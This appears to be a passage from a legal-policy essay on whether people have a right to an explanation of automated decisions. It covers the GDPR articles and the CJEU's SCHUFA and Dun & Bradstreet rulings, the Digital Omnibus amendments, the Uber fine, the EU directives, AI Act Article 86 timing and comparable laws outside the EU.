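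But the disclosures in the table amount to a system-level explanation plus a justification, so the proposal demands more explanation, at an earlier stage. Individual explanations would also still be necessary. The agency might prove that sudden deposits usually mean hidden assets, and its inference would then be reasonable in general but false about Marta. She could use her right to contest it only if she knew that her deposit was the problem. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that legal standards give people grounds to demand the limited explanation needed to show whether the decision-maker followed those standards.

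### Reasons that restrain nobody

*The Case Against Explainability* denies that a duty to give reasons would make an agency's automated decisions more careful, although Marta might expect it to. Law requires reasons partly because of their effect on the person who gives them. An official who has to write them down works more slowly, worries about what colleagues and appeal courts will think, and avoids decisions that would be hard to defend. Jurors usually don't have to give reasons, but having to deliberate with one another restrains them in a different way.

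A model has no social motive for explaining its predictions. Explanation software typically describes a prediction after the model has made it, and the model does not use the description. The paper also expresses doubt that these descriptions help people contest decisions, or that a machine can acknowledge anyone's dignity by giving reasons.

Machine explanations may be too effective at one traditional function of reasons, which is to make people more willing to accept a decision. An explanation meant to help Marta object could persuade her to give up. The paper cites research in which people complied more readily with a computerized request when it came with an empty justification, and it notes that language models can write convincing explanations of wrong answers. According to a 2017 review that the paper discusses, research on making users trust a system or follow its advice had grown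 sharply, while research on making systems transparent had not.

In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that recent EU case law gives people a right to an explanation, but not to an accurate one. Metikoš points out that controllers write and select the explanations of their own decisions, although they have an interest in avoiding blame. They don't have to reveal the mathematical formula, so outsiders have little to check the explanation against. Research on procedural justice shows that people value transparency and participation even when these don't affect the result, so a courteous explanation could calm someone who ought to appeal.

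Defenders can answer the point about restraint by arguing that a duty to explain restrains the people who design and use the model. Whoever chose the bank-balance indicator would have to tell every flagged claimant about it, and would soon hear from those with insurance payouts. In Houston, according to the teachers' union, the lawsuit over secret scores in practice ended dismissals based on them. *The Case Against Explainability* accepts that a duty to explain may influence designers and deployers, but expects the effect to be weak and calls for more research. It does not measure this effect, and the Houston case is only one example to the contrary.

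Reasons also help the person who receives them, regardless of the decider's psychology. They would show Marta which suspicion to answer, whether it came from a person or a program.

The objection that explanations sedate people is harder to answer, because it depends only on the controller having something to hide. But it is an objection to explanations that nobody can check, which is why Metikoš wants to reform the right rather than abolish it. The reform would require high-stakes decisions to rely on models simple enough for people to understand directly, and would give critical outsiders as much access as possible. *The Case Against Explainability* is more hostile to the right but acknowledges that it offers no alternative.

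### A person who decides

In *From digital rights to international human rights*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany describes a more direct remedy, a right to have a human make the decision. He traces it to a French law of 1978 that prohibited certain decisions based solely on automated profiling. Versions have since appeared in EU law, in China and in an African Union treaty, though they differ on whether they ban such decisions, let people opt out of them or let people appeal them.

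In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) examines whether this right is becoming a human right by comparing the case for it with the justifications for earlier additions to the list of human rights. Those justifications usually combined moral arguments for a universal right, an analysis of the problem, including costs and benefits, and evidence of broad political support. Shany finds plenty of moral argument and analysis for a right to a human decision. Lawmakers have seldom claimed broad international support for it, but Shany expects this to change because such laws are spreading.

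One argument for a human decision is that a machine cannot feel compassion for Marta and deals with her as a set of data. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, suggests that people may find it humiliating to be under a machine's authority and to have no meaningful part in decisions about their own lives. These objections do not depend on error or secrecy, and no explanation, however good, would remove them. But a right to a human decision is harder to derive from existing human rights than a right to explanation is. Shany says it would have to be an entirely new right, so it is more open to the charge of rights inflation.

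Shany's proposal would accept effective oversight or an appeal to a person in place of a human decision made from scratch, provided that the person can really reconsider the result. A reviewer may still miss mistakes without seeing how the result was produced. Marta already had a human caseworker, but he won't think to ask where her brother lives if he can't see what produced her score. Shany therefore keeps duties of notice and transparency alongside the right. Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025) takes a similar position on human-rights courts. It argues against fully automating rulings on treaty violations and says the tools that advise human judges should be explainable.

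### Whether people explain themselves any better

The demand for a human decision rests on the doubtful assumption that humans are easier to hold to account than machines. People can be sincerely wrong about why they made a decision. Górski draws on legal realism, which holds that a judge's stated reasons may leave out the intuition or bias behind a ruling. Taylor notes that nobody ever examined actuaries and bank managers as closely as a right to explanation would require us to examine the automated systems that replace them. Taylor also cites the philosopher Alex London, who points out that many medical recommendations backed by strong evidence are not well explained either.

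This is the parity objection. If we accept decisions from people whose reasoning is opaque, it seems arbitrary to reject decisions from opaque machines. Doing so could also cause harm, because an agency might give up a carefully tested model and return to caseworkers whose mistakes nobody counts. The model is even easier to question in one respect, since an engineer can rerun it on Marta's file without the €9,000 and see how the score changes, which no one can do with a caseworker.

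One reply concerns scale. Shany argues that AI systems can do familiar things with much greater scope and speed, so a state may need stronger reasons to give a task to them than to a person. A caseworker who distrusts large deposits mistreats only the people whose files he handles, and the colleague who hears their appeal may not share his suspicion. The same error in a national fraud model applies to every claimant at every office. This is a good argument for explaining systems to regulators and the public, but a weaker one for giving each claimant an individual explanation.

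Opacity may also be deliberate. SAS and Northpointe chose to keep their methods secret, whereas nobody made human minds opaque on purpose, and a court can at least question an official as a witness. Taylor distinguishes secrecy from the opacity of a system that even its designers cannot follow. If a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons. The parity objection therefore doesn't excuse an organization that understands its system but refuses to explain it, though it still applies to models that nobody understands.

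The most important reply is that many human decision-makers already have to give reasons. Shany points out that international human-rights law obliges courts to provide legal reasoning for their judgments, and American welfare officials have had a similar duty since *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The law deals with the opacity of judges by requiring reasons that other people can test on appeal. Equal treatment would hold automated decisions to the same standard. An agency could no more justify a decision by citing only a high score than a judge could justify a ruling by citing only a feeling, though the agency would not have to describe every calculation inside its model.

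The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think machines should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Parity alone cannot justify that higher standard, and it helps little where people owe no reasons, as when a private employer simply prefers another candidate. One could conclude that the employer owes no reasons when software decides either, or that employers should have owed reasons all along. Taylor warns that the second answer would require overhauling banking, medicine, policing and much else, so the case for it would have to be very strong. Parity alone would still help Marta a great deal, because her agency would owe her reasons if a caseworker had made the whole decision himself.

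## Whether EU data protection law contains the right

The GDPR obliges controllers to tell people something about automated decisions. Lawyers began arguing about how much they must disclose in 2016, the year the EU adopted the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled most of the dispute in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

### The provisions

The dispute centers on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15. Each article also creates a duty to tell people that automated decision-making exists and what it may mean for them.

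| Provision | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The controller collects data from the person | The controller must supply the information unasked |
| Article 14 | The controller gets the data from somewhere else | The same duty |
| Article 15 | The person asks | A right to the same information and to a copy of the data |
| Article 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions and safeguards |

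Article 22 has three exceptions. A controller may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

That list does not include an explanation, but Recital 71 repeats the three safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered remarks at the start of an EU law in which the legislators give their reasons for its rules, and they create no rights themselves. On explanation, the GDPR's binding articles contain only the vaguer phrase about logic.

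That phrase is much older than machine learning. The French data protection law of 1978, which also contained the early limits on automated profiling that Shany describes, let people learn and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated processing when someone used its results against them. This right applied even when an official took the final step, so it would have helped Marta. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread a narrower version across the member states. People could obtain "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing" of their data, but states had to guarantee this only for solely automated decisions. The GDPR added the word "meaningful" and kept the limit, requiring the information "at least in those cases".

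### An argument over text

Goodman and Flaxman, of Oxford, started the dispute with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), a short paper written mainly for people who work in machine learning. They thought the GDPR would in effect allow people to ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them. An adequate answer would at least relate the inputs to the predictions, so that a loan applicant could find out which features counted most, or whether belonging to a minority lowered her chances. They focused more on whether engineers could build systems that provide such answers than on whether the GDPR's articles required them.

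Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi examined the articles closely and concluded that the right did not exist. They argued as follows:

- A recital can help to interpret an unclear article, but it can't add a right that the article lacks.
- The omission from Article 22 looks deliberate. In 2014 the European Parliament had voted for a version that listed an explanation among the binding safeguards, and the final negotiations left those words only in the recital.
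- Articles 13 and 14 generally apply around the time the controller obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain.
- Article 15 uses the same words, so they should mean the same thing there. It also mentions the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which suggests information about the future.

On this reading, people have a right to be informed about a system but no right to an individual explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommended that legislators add a right to such an explanation to Article 22.

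Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that Articles 13 to 15 already contain the right, whether or not anyone uses the word "explanation". A person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, so there is no reason to limit the answer to what the controller knew beforehand. They also argued that the information must be meaningful to the person concerned, who usually has no technical training. She must at least be able to use it to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

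The drafting history is the best evidence for Wachter and colleagues' view. It shows that legislators removed explanation from the safeguards in Article 22, but not that they wanted to narrow Article 15, which contains a different right with its own history. The argument from identical wording is weak, because the same words can require different information from a company that has just collected someone's address than from one that has already turned her down.

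Neither side could fully account for Recital 71's reference to a decision reached "after such assessment", which in Parliament's version had meant an assessment by a human. Read literally, the recital might provide for an explanation only of the decision that a human reviewer makes after looking at the case again.

### When a score is a decision

All of this concerned decisions based solely on automated processing, which companies could easily deny making. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay and sends it to lenders. Because of such a score, a lender turned down a person known in the court papers as OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data and logic behind the score, and asked it to delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but did not reveal the individual factors or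 their weights. According to the National Law Review, it also argued that any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU gave "decision" in Article 22 a broad meaning, which can include the calculation of a score. An agency makes a solely automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If SCHUFA was right that only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have counted on an explanation from either. The agency would not have had to give one, and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU regarded this as a gap in people's protection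 that companies could use to get around Article 22.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the CJEU had interpreted Article 22. The judges also resolved an older disagreement about the article's form. They held that it prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected objects, even though its text speaks of a "right not to be subject" to them.

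As the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, credit agencies now have to comply with Article 22 themselves, instead of leaving it to lenders. They also have to answer requests about the logic of their scores. But the law firm Arthur Cox notes that the judgment did not determine how detailed their answers must be.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

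An Austrian case did determine this. A mobile phone operator refused to give or extend a contract to a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet showed that she could not afford €10 a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, pleading trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019.

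Even then she got no explanation. The agency had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it added nothing after losing. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided this was enough. Strangely, the information the agency had sent her also included a score that showed her to be an excellent credit risk.

CK challenged the city's decision in court. The Vienna court now had to work out exactly what the agency owed her, so it appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

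- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Vienna court thought that without all this, a controller could send people false information and nobody would notice. It asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required controllers to disclose this much.

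### What the court said CK was owed

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU first compared the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in several of the EU's languages, all of which have equal legal force. The French and Dutch versions emphasize that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The English "meaningful" can refer both to how understandable information is and to its value. The court combined these senses instead of choosing one. It also noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". It concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to reach a specific result.

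The judges then turned to Article 12, which requires a controller to communicate concisely and in plain language. This counts against the expert's formula. A controller cannot satisfy Article 15 by sending someone a complex formula, "such as an algorithm", or a detailed description of every step, because she would not understand either. The judges referred to guidelines in which EU regulators tell controllers to find simple ways to describe the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but do not necessarily expect them to disclose the full algorithm.

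A company can't meet its duty to explain by giving a customer mathematics she can't follow, but she generally can't demand the mathematics if the company has explained the decision well in words. The judges also ruled that a system's complexity doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it, and that the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used.

The most important step in the judges' reasoning was that a person can't properly use her Article 22 rights to express her point of view and contest the decision unless she first understands the reasons for it. They therefore held that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached about her. They took this from the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the advice given in the case by one of the court's own legal advisers. The court's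 press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The judgment contradicts Wachter and colleagues on the main point. The explanation must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so a general description of the system is not enough. The judges reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had, since they found the right in Article 15 and read that article in the light of its purpose. They used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article, which even Wachter and colleagues accepted as legitimate. They took the recital to promise an explanation of the automated decision itself. They did not discuss the words "after such assessment" or how Parliament's safeguard had ended up in the recital, so the argument from the drafting history remains unanswered.

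### Saying what would have changed the result

The judges also suggested to the Vienna court that, for a credit profile like CK's, it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a customer can understand without knowing any statistics. If CK learned that she would have got the contract with another address, she would know that the agency was judging her by her neighborhood and could argue that this had nothing to do with her ability to pay €10.

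Whether it would be enough depends on which changes the controller mentions. Suppose the judgment applied to Marta's fraud score of 0.81, with the €9,000 insurance payment contributing 0.60 and her brother's register entry 0.21. Removing either one would have put her score below the threshold of 0.75. Her benefits agency could truthfully tell her that she would have escaped review without the payment, and leave out the register entry. She would then send in the insurer's letter and never find out about the mistake in the register.

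Other parts of the judgment reduce this risk. The agency would have to tell Marta which of her data it had used, including the register entry. The judges also noted that the opening words of Article 15 give people access to the data itself, so that they can check whether it is correct. With both, Marta could discover her brother's old address, but she would have to make the connection herself. The judges said only that a national court "could" accept a counterfactual explanation, not that every controller must provide one.

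A counterfactual explanation also doesn't justify the decision. It can show CK that a different address would have changed the result, but the judgment doesn't require the credit agency to show that addresses are a sensible way to predict who pays their phone bill. So Górski's complaint about explanations that give a customer no legal reasons and Wachter and Mittelstadt's case for controlling the inference itself both still apply.

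### The excellent score

CK's excellent score raised the question of whether an explanation has to be accurate. The judges held that if the agency had produced a different profile for the phone company, she was entitled to see it. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at that profile, including why it differed from the score sent to her.

Metikoš's claim that EU law gives no right to an accurate explanation therefore seems somewhat too strong. An account of a procedure that the agency did not use would breach Article 15, because it would not describe what the agency "actually applied". Metikoš is more convincing on whether people can check that an explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to do this, and the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, which was designed for that purpose. CK had good reason to be suspicious,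 because someone with excellent credit should not have trouble getting a cheap phone contract. Most people who receive a false but plausible explanation would have no such clue. If a controller objects that the missing details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Human right or statutory right

The judges referred to fundamental rights several times, but they did not hold that the EU Charter itself gives CK a right to an explanation. In describing the purpose of the GDPR, they said that it aims at a high level of protection for these rights, especially the right to data protection in Article 8 of the Charter, which supplements the right to private life in Article 7. They mentioned the right to an effective remedy, in Article 47, only when discussing how a court should handle information that a controller wants to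 keep from the other side.

The argument is that CK needs an explanation to contest the decision, as Article 22 of the GDPR allows her to do. This is a linkage argument, but the right that explanation serves here is statutory. If legislators repealed both provisions, the argument would no longer support her claim.

A claimant would then have to rely on the Charter directly, and her chances would probably depend on who had made the decision. In the air passenger case of 2022, the CJEU reasoned from Article 47 about what passengers must be able to understand. Marta, whose agency is part of the state, could try to build on that ruling if her benefits came under EU law. The ruling would help CK less, because her dispute was with a private company over a contract she had no right to. Article 8 of the Charter guarantees everyone access to data collected about them, and one could argue that this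 access is of little use without the logic behind a score. The CJEU did not need to decide this in *Dun & Bradstreet*, because the GDPR already gave CK what she wanted.

National legislatures have less freedom than the EU's to restrict the right of access. Article 23 of the GDPR lets them do so only if the restriction respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate. The Court of Justice mentioned this limit when it rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret.

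### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these provisions as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments intended to simplify the GDPR and other digital laws. Article 22 of the GDPR now begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposed version would instead begin by allowing controllers to make such decisions, but only in the same three situations as now.

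The Commission presented this change as a clarification. EDRi (2026) objects that it moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The reordering might change little in practice, since the three situations stay the same, but it would weaken the textual basis for the CJEU's view that Article 22 is a prohibition.

The proposed change to the contract exception matters more. Today a controller may automate a decision if that is "necessary" for the contract, which is somewhat difficult for a phone company to show if an employee could easily review applications. Under the proposal, it would not matter whether a human could make the decision instead, so companies could fully automate more decisions. Article 15 would still cover these decisions, so CK's right to an explanation would survive, and more people might have it. But they would have an explanation instead of a human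 decision-maker, which is a bad exchange if, as Shany believes, people are owed a human decision-maker.

An amendment to Article 12 could be more dangerous for the right to an explanation, because it concerns the requests through which people obtain one. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Someone who asks why she was refused a loan so that she can challenge the refusal could be accused of such abuse. In 2023, however, the CJEU had held that a patient who wanted her dental records to prepare a claim against her dentist did not have to give a reason for her request and was entitled to a first copy free of charge.

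Employees have also used access requests for purposes beyond data protection. Uber drivers, for example, used them to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles by netzpolitik.org. The collection also covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. EU data protection authorities wanted the test to be whether the requester had an abusive intention, since the GDPR protects other fundamental rights too, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their joint opinion.

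The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, moved some way in this direction. In May 2026 a draft by the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) restored the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, along with the safeguards of human intervention and contestation. It still allowed a controller to automate a decision that a human could have made. The draft replaced the Commission's test for access requests with one of demonstrated abusive intention, but its example was a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A controller facing a lawsuit might try to stretch those words to cover a claimant who is merely collecting evidence. The draft also relaxed the duty to give notice in simple dealings, such as those between a craftsman and his clients, but not where the controller makes decisions that Article 22 covers.

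The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Public debate about it has mostly concerned other issues. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, for example, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents.

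The European Parliament has yet to agree on its own position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June, which largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which the privacy group noyb analyzes in its *Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, and people in CK's situation can rely on the 2025 judgment.

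## Which decisions are covered, in the EU and elsewhere

The GDPR requires controllers to explain a decision only if it was solely automated, meaning that no human took a meaningful part in it. CK could demand an explanation because a computer had in effect decided about her phone contract, but a caseworker stopped Marta's payments, so she can't count on the same right. Marta can still ask for a copy of her data, which should include her score of 0.81, but the agency may refuse to tell her how the system calculated it.

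Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation depends on how an organization divides work between its software and its staff, so it is not a general right based on what a decision does to someone. Two claimants with the same score and the same suspension can have different rights if one office lets the software send the letter and the other has a caseworker consider the file first.

Marta could use an argument from the SCHUFA case. If caseworkers suspend payments almost every time the system flags someone, the score itself may count as the decision. But she would need figures on how often caseworkers disagree with the system, and only the agency has those.

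### The fine on Uber

Regulators enforce the rule on solely automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR penalty after Meta's €1.2 billion, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the decision. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours to raise fares, or when customers rated them too low. It permanently deactivated the accounts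 of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

The European Data Protection Board says these incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, whereas Gore-Langton says they began in 2020. The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR by making solely automated decisions about drivers, and Article 13 by telling them too little about this automated decision-making. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The authority accepts that the violations have ended. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

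The fine is large, but it came four years after the conduct ended. Uber breached Article 13 through what it told drivers about its automated decisions, not through how it answered a driver who asked about his own suspension, so the fine establishes little about individual explanations.

Under Uber's changed policy, once a person genuinely reviews each suspension, the decision is not solely automated, so the GDPR no longer requires Uber to explain it. The driver therefore loses his claim to know why the software picked him out.

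### Platform workers and borrowers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 closes this gap for drivers and couriers. It covers decisions that an automated system takes or merely supports, and it protects the self-employed as well as employees. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Article 11 then gives the worker a right to an explanation, which Dirutigliano and Baldini, in an article that shares its title with Vredenburgh's, *The Right to Explanation*, describe as part of a right to human review. For a suspended driver it works as follows:

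1. The platform sends written reasons, at the latest on the day the suspension takes effect.
2. The driver can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person who has the training and authority to deal with them.
3. The driver can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
4. If the suspension infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, pay compensation.

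Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Because a directive binds states, a driver generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. In a country that has missed the deadline, drivers still depend on the GDPR and existing national law.

Borrowers have a similar right under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signs off on the decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights.

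Górski's 55-year-old could use Article 18(8) if he wanted to borrow €20,000 for a car, but not if he wanted a mortgage, because the directive excludes loans secured on a home. It also excludes most loans above €100,000. CK's case would probably fall outside the directive too, since an ordinary phone contract isn't a loan. These limits make sense in a law about consumer credit, but they have little to do with how badly someone needs an explanation.

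### What Article 86 of the AI Act provides

The closest thing in EU law to a general right is Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Legislators added it late in the drafting, as Górski notes, and with little discussion of what it would mean, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page, reproduces the text. A person has the right if four conditions hold:

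- A deployer took a decision about them on the basis of an AI system's output. (A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity.)
- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act, other than in point 2 of that list.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

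The article can cover decisions taken by a human, so the caseworker's involvement doesn't exclude Marta. The fourth condition depends on her own view of the harm, which *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) calls "unusually claimant-friendly". The accompanying recital is narrower, since it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. An agency whose caseworkers make real inquiries of their own might rely on that word, though it does not appear in the binding article.

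Annex III covers biometrics, education, employment, policing, migration, the courts and essential services such as public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance. Article 86 excludes point 2 of the annex, which concerns safety components in critical infrastructure. Under that point, Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

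The entry on benefits covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Marta's agency could argue that its model only selects files for review and so falls outside the entry. That argument seems weak when the selection led directly to a suspension.

The agency might have a stronger argument that its system isn't AI at all. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 86 may therefore not apply if the agency's staff decided how many points to add for a sudden deposit, as the Dutch government's account of SyRI suggests its officials did. Oddly, the agency would then owe no explanation of a system it could easily explain, while an agency using a neural network would owe one.

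If the article does apply, Marta can ask for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale reads this narrowly and finds nothing in it about how the system produced its output. On that reading, the agency could tell her that the system flagged her file and that the caseworker then stopped her payments because of an unexplained €9,000 and an apparent second earner at her address. That would be enough for her to answer both suspicions. But if the caseworker's only reason was the high score, the main element of the decision would be the number 0.81, and the agency would not have to explain how the system produced it.

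BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) takes a broader view, arguing that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. BEUC is a federation of consumer organizations that says it successfully called for the article. The recital supports BEUC's reading, because it says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet*. If it applied that reasoning to the article, an agency that relied on a score would have to say what made the score high.

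The duty to explain falls on the deployer, which may have bought the system and know little about it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that deployers could build their explanations from information the Act requires the system's provider to give them. Article 86 sets no deadline for an answer. Someone who gets no answer can complain to the national authority that supervises the Act.

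Article 86 doesn't apply where EU or national law makes an exception, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. CK would therefore have to rely on the GDPR, a consumer refused a car loan on the Consumer Credit Directive, and a suspended driver on the Platform Work Directive. AlgoSoc concludes that the GDPR overshadows the article, which may have limited practical effect. That is a fair description for solely automated decisions. Where a person makes the final decision, the GDPR usually gives no such right, so Article 86 would add one for benefits claimants, job applicants, students and asylum seekers.

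### When Article 86 takes effect

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force a few days before that date, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1.

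Mahale concludes that people have had the right since 2 August. If so, Marta could send her request today, but the rules that would support it don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk decision-making system. That duty is in Section 3, so it also applies only from December 2027. Until then, Marta would have a right to ask about a system that the Act doesn't require anyone to tell her about.

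The duties to document systems and record their operation do not apply yet either. Once they do, deployers will generally have to keep the logs for only six months, and Mahale points out that the Act prescribes no minimum content for them except for remote biometric identification. If a claimant learned about her score in the seventh month, the agency might already have lawfully deleted the record of it.

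The European Commission, however, told member states in December 2025 that no system counts as high-risk while Section 1 does not apply. According to its *Omnibus VII* (2025), Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because nobody would yet be subject to it. The Commission was describing its own proposal, in which the new date was more flexible, but the final regulation postpones the same section. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) also ties the article's practical reach to December 2027.

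The Commission's reading fits the text better. Annex III describes its entries as systems that are high-risk under Article 6, and Article 6 also exempts some of them, so being listed isn't enough to make a system high-risk. The reasons given for the delay support the other reading. The legislators cited late technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist, but an agency needs neither to tell Marta why it stopped her benefits. No court has decided the question.

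The rule for older systems is a further obstacle to Mahale's reading. The amended Article 111(2) exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the postponed date of December 2027, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Every system in use in December 2026 predates the cutoff. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore prevents anyone from using Article 86 at present, even if the legislators never postponed Article 86 itself. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the accompanying recital presents it mainly as a grace period for providers and mentions matters such as certification, not the rights of people affected by decisions.

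On the literal reading, the date depends on the system:

| Annex III system | When people can use Article 86 |
|---|---|
| First on the market or in use from 2 December 2027 | From its first use |
| Older, with a significant design change from that date on | From the change |
| Older, unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older, unchanged, for private use | Never |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same 2030 date for public authorities. Marta's agency could therefore keep its present model and owe her no explanation under Article 86 for more than three years. A private employer could in theory put off the duty to explain indefinitely by never redesigning its hiring software. Few employers are likely to keep the same software indefinitely, but how long they can delay will depend largely on whether routine retraining counts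 as a significant change.

### Rules outside the EU

Other legal systems also limit the right, though they draw the line in different places.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108+ | Any in which the results of data processing are applied to the person | The reasoning behind the processing | Human rights |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Those that AI makes or substantially informs, if human rights are significantly affected | Enough to contest the decision | Human rights |
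| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and similar adverse actions | The specific main reasons | Equal treatment and consumer protection |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Important decisions that an automated system materially influences | What was decided and the system's role | Consumer protection |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant solely automated decisions | Information about the decision | Data protection |
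| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | No rule on automated decisions | A summary of the data and how they are processed | Privacy |

The two Council of Europe treaties have the broadest wording, and both would cover Marta, but neither was in force by the end of 2025. Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty, needs 38 ratifications. The AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, needs only five, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The AI convention leaves states some choice about how to deal with private companies, so it would help someone in Marta's position more reliably than someone in CK's.

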